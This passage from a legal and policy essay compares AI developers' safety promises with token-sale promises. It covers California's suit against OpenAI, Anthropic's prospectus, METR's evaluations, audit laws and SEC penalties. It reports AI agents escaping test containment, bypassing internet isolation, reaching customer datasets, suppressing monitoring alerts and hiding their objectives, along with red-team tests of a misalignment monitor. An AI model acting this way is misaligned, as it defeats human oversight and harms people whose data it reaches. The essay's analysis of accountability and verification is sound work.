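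Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Outsiders have rarely been able to establish this kind of breach by comparing published frameworks with system cards. The state will need the text of each policy on the relevant date and a record of what the staff did to prove it.

#### The losses of control

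According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

That is a large gap, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI made a false statement. OpenAI may have counted minor incidents for investigators and left them out of its public reports. If it presented the 27 as a complete list, or described losses of control as rare, the missing cases could make what it published a half-truth. If it presented them as examples, the state's argument would be weaker. Fifty escapes that happened before OpenAI assured the public that its test environments were secure would also be far more damaging than fifty that it found when it searched its records after July.

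The state has had trouble getting those details. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to describe every incident it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even subpoenas had produced little evidence by the time he sued. A court can order a company to hand over more, but that takes time.

#### OpenAI's response

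OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has dealt constructively with the attorney general. He pointed to technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI had acknowledged in its August 26 report that models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said the July incident had not affected customer data, though Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

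Pusateri has a point about other labs, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported intrusions by their own models. Those reports may be a reason to investigate these companies as well, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI described its own testing inaccurately. The improvements made since July also don't affect whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true when it gave them.

#### Why the state used other laws

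The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a prosecutor can argue that a breach of another statute is unfair competition without citing that statute in the caption. But neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions SB 53 among the state's claims, and the complaint's opening summary doesn't rely on it.

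The older law also prohibits "fraudulent" practices, which under California decisions means practices likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that a particular person relied on the assurances or that anyone lost money. He also does not have to connect each assurance to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and he can rely on statements from before 2026. But the maximum penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, although the state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any related profits.

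Private plaintiffs would find the same law harder to use. Since 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Someone who merely felt less safe after the July intrusion could not meet that condition.

The state could pursue its nuisance claim even if a judge decided that everything OpenAI told people was literally true. Bonta argues that OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough protection and so interfered with rights that the whole community shares. He wants a court to order it to stop. The closest California precedent is probably a 2017 appeals court ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint stayed on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas OpenAI can argue that the test is over and the flaw repaired. The state is likely to respond by pointing to the 80 other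 incidents.

### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed and profit ahead of safety, dismissed experts' warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the complaint contains four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his reckless and willful conduct.

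Other states filed similar suits in October, and at least eight were suing OpenAI by mid-November, according to Boone. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve the model.

These suits involve people who used the product and may have believed OpenAI's claims about it, so they resemble ordinary consumer cases more than California's suit does. They will test whether a general assurance of safety is specific enough to be false. We will learn less from them about promises that few users read, such as those to test for biological weapons or secure a model's weights.

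### What the AI washing cases covered

The SEC calls false claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing." Its best-known cases involve small firms that exaggerated what their technology could do.

| Company and date of SEC action | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser, March 2024 | It used clients' spending and social media data to help its AI choose investments | It had not used the data in that way |
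| Global Predictions, an investment adviser, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not substantiate the claim |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, January 2025 | Its AI product removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and at first the speech technology came from another company |
| Nate, a shopping app, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Contract workers completed them by hand, according to the charges against its founder |

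Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero.

As in the REcoin and Centra Tech cases, the companies had described abilities they supposedly already had, so the SEC did not have to judge a forecast. The evidence of what Delphia knew was unusually clear. The SEC found that Delphia had admitted to examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using client data as advertised, and then kept making the claim.

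A false statement about safety could fit the same pattern. "Our staff review every alert from the monitoring system" is a claim about present operations, much like Presto's claim about drive-through orders, and an investigator could compare it with the logs. The SEC would also have to show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. That was easy to show in the case of Nate, whose whole business was automation. An investor in an AI developer might even profit for a while if the developer skipped a safety test and so released a product sooner. The California case makes materiality easier to argue, since poor containment can now bring lawsuits and court orders as well as bad publicity.

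### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a US company files before first selling shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which buyers receive. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares were due to begin trading on Nasdaq on November 19, and the sale to close on November 20.

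*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports an $81 billion share sale that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of the shares, so Anthropic's own proceeds come to roughly $79 billion before fees. That is about three times PwC's total for all token sales in 2017 and 2018.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company made a preliminary filing in June. No public version appears to have followed by early December. A confidential draft creates no prospectus liability because nobody can buy shares based on it.

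#### How the filing describes safety

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic links its legal structure to a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". That claim would be hard to prove false because it sets no standard. Other statements on the cover are easier to test. Anthropic writes that the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people affected by its conduct and with its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also writes that its Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board.

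In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, an investor who took the sentence to mean that safety-minded trustees had the last word would be mistaken, but the qualifier "generally" and the pages on governance would give Anthropic a defense.

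The warnings are blunter than the commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warned that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because models do a growing share of that work. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that insurers, even collectively, might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

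#### How a prospectus differs from a blog post

Anthropic had written much of this before in blog posts and essays. Repeating it in a registration statement made it easier to sue over, because buyers who sue under section 11 of the Securities Act don't have to prove the defendant's state of mind, as they would under Rule 10b-5. They usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement either. If the shares fall, Anthropic can reduce the damages only by proving that something other than the misstatement caused the fall.

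Section 11 also makes directors, the executives who signed the registration statement and the banks that sold the shares potentially liable. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A bank therefore has its own reason to ask whether a safety test took place, whereas nobody had such a reason to check a token seller's white paper.

Under section 11, the statements have to be accurate as of the date the registration statement took effect, so a later change of plan is not enough to support a claim. At the end of November, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A shareholder suing over the pause under section 11 would have to show that the prospectus was already misleading on November 18, perhaps because the company had made the decision by then.

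Registration does not mean that the SEC has checked what Anthropic wrote. The cover of the prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack that Section 11 protects only people who bought shares covered by the registration statement in question, so it gives no claim to someone hurt by a model.

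Anthropic's blog posts carry more legal risk after the listing. Shareholders who sue over a post can ask a court to presume that they relied on it, which token buyers rarely could. But Anthropic can now use the 1995 safe harbor, which did not cover its prospectus, for forecasts it makes as a reporting company.

### Whether liability leads developers to promise less

A cautious lawyer might advise a developer facing these claims to publish less. An article on the website *The State of AI* made a related argument before Anthropic filed. It said the company had been able to speak candidly about catastrophe without consequence, and predicted that a prospectus would change this because every admission would be available to plaintiffs and hostile politicians.

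Anthropic's transparency page lists its Responsible Scaling Policy separately from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. The duty to follow a framework applies to the compliance document, so this arrangement would let a company put its firmest promises in a voluntary policy and leave them out of the binding one. But Anthropic published the first version of its policy more than two years before SB 53 took effect, so it did not call the policy voluntary to escape the law. A lie about catastrophic risk in the voluntary policy would still be illegal, since SB 53's ban on misstating that risk covers any document.

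The filing is weaker evidence for the objection than it might seem to be. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, while making the rest of its plan to slow development depend on the whole industry. Amodei had already attached that condition in his essay, so the prospectus repeated an existing limit rather than adding one after lawyers became involved.

Misstatement law also gives an honest developer little reason to withhold a plan, because dropping the plan later does not make the original statement false. The pressure to promise less comes mainly from SB 53's separate duty to follow the framework. A legislature worried about this pressure could soften that duty without permitting false statements.

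Losing some promises would also do little harm. Token sellers faced little practical risk of liability for their white papers and freely promised protections they never put in the code. Buyers would have been better off with fewer promises if they could rely on them.

I'd be more worried about candid reporting than about promises, and the California case shows why.

 

Bonta supports his claims partly with OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Even a well-intentioned company may publish less research after seeing it quoted in a complaint, because an accurate report of a failure can help prove that an earlier assurance was false. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring such reports. SB 53 requires them only for a narrow class of incidents, which did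 not include the July intrusion.

### Whether warnings cancel liability

A developer might also try to protect itself by warning investors about every possible failure, since they may then find it hard to argue that the company hid anything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

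This is partly right for forecasts. A court would read Anthropic's hopes for safe AI together with its warnings, and a shareholder who lost money after a catastrophe could hardly claim that nobody had warned of it. But length alone is a poor measure of candor, because the same section also covers competition, regulation and a dispute with the Pentagon, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine business problem.

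Warnings give much less protection when the harm they describe has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook over a warning that misuse of users' data could harm its business. The shareholders alleged that a serious misuse had already occurred, which would make "could" misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

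That reasoning matters for AI developers because their models have already broken out of tests. A prospectus that warned only that models "could" escape would be misleading if the company knew they already had. Anthropic publicly disclosed four intrusions before it filed, and under section 11 it would have a defense against any buyer it could prove knew about them. A developer that had kept such incidents secret would not have that defense, even if its prospectus warned at length that models could escape.

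Warnings to investors also don't correct what a company tells everyone else. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the filing contains little about the risks to the public and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. People who never bought shares had no reason to read the investor prospectus, so it would be a weak defense against a consumer protection claim. Its warnings could even support the claim. Bonta cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company understood the danger while assuring the public that it had the right safeguards.

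## Independent verification: who checks, who pays and what they can see

A lawsuit can force a company to open its records, but usually only after something has gone wrong. An independent verifier could check a safety promise earlier, but outsiders would still see little of the evidence and would have to decide whether to trust the verifier. Token buyers faced the same decision about the firms that rated token sales and reviewed their code.

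### Ratings that sellers paid for

ICO Rating, a Russian company, published research reports and ratings on token sales. In August 2019 the SEC found that between December 2017 and July 2018 the company had taken money from projects it rated without telling its readers. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to give up $106,998, including interest, and pay a penalty of $162,000.

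The SEC applied section 17(b) of the Securities Act, which forbids anyone paid by a security's seller to promote it without disclosing the payment and its amount. The SEC therefore did not have to show that any rating was wrong. Paid ratings are legal if raters disclose the payment. Disclosure helps readers to discount a rating but doesn't make it more accurate.

Coinschedule, a tracking site that gave projects a "trust score", had a similar problem. In July 2021 the SEC found that its operator, Blotics, had taken undisclosed payments from sellers for listing their tokens. Blotics agreed to give up $43,000 plus interest and pay a penalty of $154,434. Cohney and colleagues took their list of large sales from Coinschedule, but this does not undermine their audit, because they used the site to find sales and not to judge them.

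Other ratings were more informative. Roosenboom and colleagues found that projects with higher ratings from cryptocurrency experts were more successful at raising money. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in FinTech*, the economists Jongsub Lee, Tao Li and Donghwa Shin found that tokens rated favorably by a varied group of online analysts also performed better in the long run.

A project's success at raising money is weak evidence that its rating was accurate, because a high rating could itself attract buyers to a poor project. Later performance is a better test, although token prices are a poor guide to whether the seller delivered what it promised. A direct test would compare each rating with what the seller had delivered by the dates in its roadmap.

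### What a smart contract audit covered

Sellers could also hire a security firm to audit a smart contract. The firm read a particular version of the code and ran automated tools on it, looking for known kinds of flaw, such as a calculation that overflows or a sensitive function that anyone can call. It gave the seller a list of problems ranked by severity, and often checked the repairs.

The audit covered only that version of the code and checked whether an attacker could exploit it. It did not normally cover whether the code's rules matched the white paper, who held the private keys, or whether anyone was building the product. In the academic audit of fifty token sales, researchers looked for the promised rules in the code but ignored security flaws, so a token could pass one audit and fail the other.

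An audit could also miss a flaw of the kind it was meant to find. The founders of The DAO, the investment fund that lost almost a third of its ether in 2016, had told buyers that a leading security company spent five days on the code and that "no stone was left unturned". But when a holder withdrew ether, the contract sent the payment before reducing the holder's balance. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract updated the balance, and so withdrew the same money again and again.

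### What to ask about a verifier

ICO Rating's hidden payments are a reason to ask who selects and pays a verifier. The code audits show that readers also need to know what the verifier could inspect and what standard it applied. The DAO's buyers heard about the security review from the founders, so it matters who may publish the findings. Someone also has to act on a bad finding for the check to change anything.

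The best evidence on how selecting and paying auditors affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. In the control group, each plant chose and paid its auditor as usual, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

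In the other group, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. A second inspector could also repeat the pollution readings, whereas two experts can look at the same AI model and honestly disagree about the risk.

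### Following a framework and having a good one

A verifier can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework requires the developer to test each model's biological knowledge before release and add safeguards if the score is above a set level. To check compliance, an auditor needs the test records, scores and release dates. A developer could pass this check every year even if its test detected nothing. Checking whether the framework is good enough requires someone to judge whether the test would detect a dangerous model and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

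A developer's compliance with its own safety framework is easier to audit than safety itself, because the developer has already written the standard. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) defends this modest kind of audit on the ground that safety benchmarks remain contested. But it warns that an auditor cannot usefully assess a statement such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Requiring audits therefore gives developers another reason to make vague promises, since an auditor can find more breaches of a precise framework.

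### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The law firm Cooley says the whole law takes effect in 2028. Under either timeline, no developer has to hire an auditor before 2028.

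The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety. A developer may not hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest, according to an alert the law firm Akerman wrote shortly before the signing. The developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and identify any material deviations. It assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends any appropriate improvements. The lead auditor signs a certification. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

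SB 315 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an auditor could check the promises about encryption and testing that outsiders can't. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, and the words "substantially" and "material" allow an auditor to excuse many lapses.

### How California lost its audit duty

California nearly adopted an audit requirement first. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amending SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill before the committee also required developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before a release, whether those evaluators were independent, and what limits the developer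 placed on what they could reveal.

The legislature dropped the audit duty before it passed SB 53 that September, most likely because of political bargaining. Technology trade groups either opposed the bill or demanded changes. Winshell reported that the bill's backers traded away safety provisions, and the audits were probably among them. A shortage of auditors cannot fully explain the decision, because the committee had already allowed more than four years for the auditing industry to grow. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

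Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the verifiers themselves. The original SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll with the state and letting the public report auditors' misconduct.

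The legal defense in SB 813 would have encouraged developers to accept inspection, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. An injured person could have lost a claim because of a certifier's mistake. AB 1405 offered no such incentive, and would mainly have helped customers and regulators find out who was doing the auditing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has gone beyond checking compliance to examine whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are sound. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of its test data.

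METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, and interviewed key employees. Among other things, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. For example, it thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning that Anthropic's tests would catch. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version listed 9 and 3, in part because Anthropic revised its report in response. Outsiders can't judge each change because they can't see the earlier drafts, but they know from METR's figures that the review had an effect.

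Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to black out. METR considered whether the stated reasons were good, whether the public's interest in seeing the text outweighed them, and whether the hidden text mattered to any disagreement. It found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance, and told readers which ones had affected its assessment.

#### Embedded evaluators

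In 2025 METR depended on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to supply, but it now has evaluators embedded at the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

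Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators working inside a developer can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. They may hear about a problem that nobody has written down, while an outside reviewer has to know which documents to ask for.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right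 to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It had seen much of the private data behind Anthropic's judgment and was less sure of that judgment than the company was.

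The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic hid little of what METR saw in 2025. METR saw far more in 2026, but readers could examine only a small part of what had persuaded it. They at least know that someone limited what METR could publish, whereas readers of a secretly paid token rating did not know about the payment.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. How independent this funding makes METR depends partly on who the donors are.

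The consulting company Accenture's role is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's rule. In September 2026 the two companies announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic had already announced a commercial partnership with Accenture in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and Accenture would build a practice around it. Accenture therefore sells services based on the product it is supposed to evaluate, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

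Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business. That only partly resolves its conflict of interest, because financial auditors were large too. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. Accenture's conflict is a little different, because much of the income at stake would come from customers who use Claude, but it also gives Accenture a reason to avoid bad news.

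When Anthropic announced the partnership, it wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

### OpenAI and the White House Accord

OpenAI's closest equivalent was much shorter. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behavior and had found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several.

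Testing whether people can get past a monitor produces clearer results than an overall judgment of risk, because they either succeed or fail. But it cannot show whether staff read the alerts, an issue in California's case against OpenAI. METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but OpenAI's framework does not require the company to continue such testing.

OpenAI has since signed a firmer but still voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. Despite its name, the accord concerns AI in general; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon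 Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump published the text on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also hosts it.

The Accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

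None of this is legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as formal industry self-regulation with only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, limit the review to a few of them and still say it had used an outside evaluator.

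The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | What the verifier can inspect | Standard | Who publishes | What follows a bad finding |
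|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer, which may not share a financial interest with the auditor | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | The developer publishes a redacted copy, and the state gets the report | The attorney general can sue over a violation |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The developer applies to a body the state has designated | What the certifier requires | The certifier's own rules | The certifier reports to the state | The developer can lose its certificate and legal defense |
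| California AB 1405, as introduced | The client, from auditors enrolled with the state | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | The public can report an auditor's misconduct, but the bill creates no general duty to fix a model |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The model, with enough access to test it | The severity of the model's risks | The developer reports to the AI Office | The AI Office can order the developer to reduce a risk |
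| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic gives access, and METR raises its own funds | Systems and staff, much as an employee could | Whether Anthropic's account of the risk is sound | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Public criticism |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic selects, and both companies invest | Access comparable to an employee's | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI gives access | The internal monitoring system, for three weeks | Whether testers can evade the monitor | METR | Public criticism |
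| White House Accord | The developer | Not defined | Whether the developer's controls work | Nobody has to, as reports go to a board committee | The committee oversees repairs |

In every case the developer either chooses the verifier or has to agree to let it in. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is the first thing to change. An Illinois auditor will have stronger rights to see documents than most other verifiers, but it will also know that the developer can hire someone else the following year.

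Anthropic now wants some of its voluntary arrangements to become law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing requirements and embedded evaluators. Such a law's value would depend heavily on whether developers could still choose which outside evaluators to admit.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Trade groups' main argument against SB 315 was that there were too few auditors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association said that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators, and urged it to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Akerman considers the concern substantial because no widely recognized certification or license exists. Even METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

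Supporters reply that a legal duty will create the demand auditors need. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, pointed to the large international accounting firms. His answer is good for compliance but weaker for adequacy. Accountants already do work close to checking whether a test took place, but very few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai argues that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

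The trade group Chamber of Progress warned that the Illinois law would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. Outside evaluators can become targets. One of them, METR, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on company equipment, as METR's six employees do, so that files need not leave the building. A harder problem is that developers can also use secrecy as a respectable excuse to hide embarrassing evidence. The 2025 pilot is a better model than trusting the company, because METR saw the redacted passages and reported publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

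Embedded evaluation is expensive, but SB 315 requires audits only of large developers. Anthropic plans to invest $1 billion over five years, a little over 1 percent of what it raised from its share sale. Cost would be a stronger objection if legislators extended the same duty to start-ups. Desai wants requirements that match the risk, so that smaller developers can afford an assessment.

An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to please it in order to be hired again, even if the two are banned from sharing financial interests. The state could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to. With about a dozen companies to audit, the list could be short. AB 1405 proposes that auditors enroll with the state, which would be a start on such a list, but enrollment alone would still let developers choose the most lenient auditor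 on it.

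## Penalties, refunds and payment on delivery

Finding that a developer broke a promise changes little if breaking it still cost less than keeping it. Token sellers faced consequences ranging from small fines to returning most of the money they had raised. State AI laws in the US rely mainly on fines, and even the maximum fine is tiny compared with what the leading developers earn.

### What four token sellers paid

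Block.one, the company behind EOS, sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018. The SEC (2019) charged it with failing to register the sale. Block.one settled for $24 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC announced no refund. CoinDesk's *EOS Maker Block.One Settles With SEC Over Unregistered Securities Sale* (2019) put the fine at 0.58 percent of the $4.1 billion raised.

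Smaller sellers got harsher terms. Blockchain of Things, a New York start-up that had raised nearly $13 million, settled the same kind of charge less than three months after Block.one and agreed to return buyers' money, according to the SEC's *Issuer Settles Unregistered ICO Charges, Agrees to Return Funds and Register Tokens* (2019). Airfox and Paragon had already accepted similar terms. The SEC did not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that only some of Block.one's buyers were in the United States.

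The SEC (2019) sued Kik over its $100 million sale of Kin, asking the court to make Kik give up the proceeds and pay a penalty. It alleged that the tokens had recently traded at about half of what the public had paid. Kik fought the case, and a judge ruled for the SEC in September 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Kik Interactive Inc* (2020), to which Kik consented, imposed a $5 million penalty but did not order Kik to return the rest of the proceeds. The SEC could propose sharing the penalty among buyers, who would then get back about five cents on the dollar. For three years, Kik also had to give 45 days' notice before selling or transferring any of the three trillion Kin it had kept.

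The Tezos sale raised about $232 million in July 2017 for a Swiss foundation, which described the payments as donations. Buyers brought a class action arguing that it was an unregistered sale of securities, and the defendants settled for $25 million in 2020. By then the network had been running for about two years and the token was trading well above its sale price, so many buyers who had kept their tokens had no loss to recover.

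| Seller | Money raised | Penalty | Penalty as a share of money raised | Money for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | $1.7 billion | $18.5 million | 1.1% | $1.224 billion, or 72% |
| Kik | $100 million | $5 million | 5.0% | No refund ordered |
| Block.one | $4.1 billion | $24 million | 0.6% | No refund announced |
| Tezos | $232 million | None | None | $25 million, or 11%, before legal fees |

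None of the four paid for failing to build what it had promised. All the cases concerned registration, so they show what it cost to skip a disclosure duty but provide very little evidence of what it would cost to miss the goals in a roadmap.

### Stopping a sale or fining it afterwards

Telegram's buyers recovered far more than the others because the SEC acted before the company delivered its tokens. Telegram had sold about 2.9 billion tokens, called Grams, to 171 initial purchasers and had promised delivery by October 31, 2019. The purchasers could then have resold the Grams to the public. On October 11 the SEC (2019) announced that it had obtained a temporary restraining order. In March 2020 the court replaced that order with a preliminary injunction that barred delivery.

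Telegram settled three months later. The SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020) puts the amount the company had to give up at $1.224 billion, less whatever it repaid to purchasers directly. Telegram had presumably spent much of the remaining 28 percent of the money it had raised.

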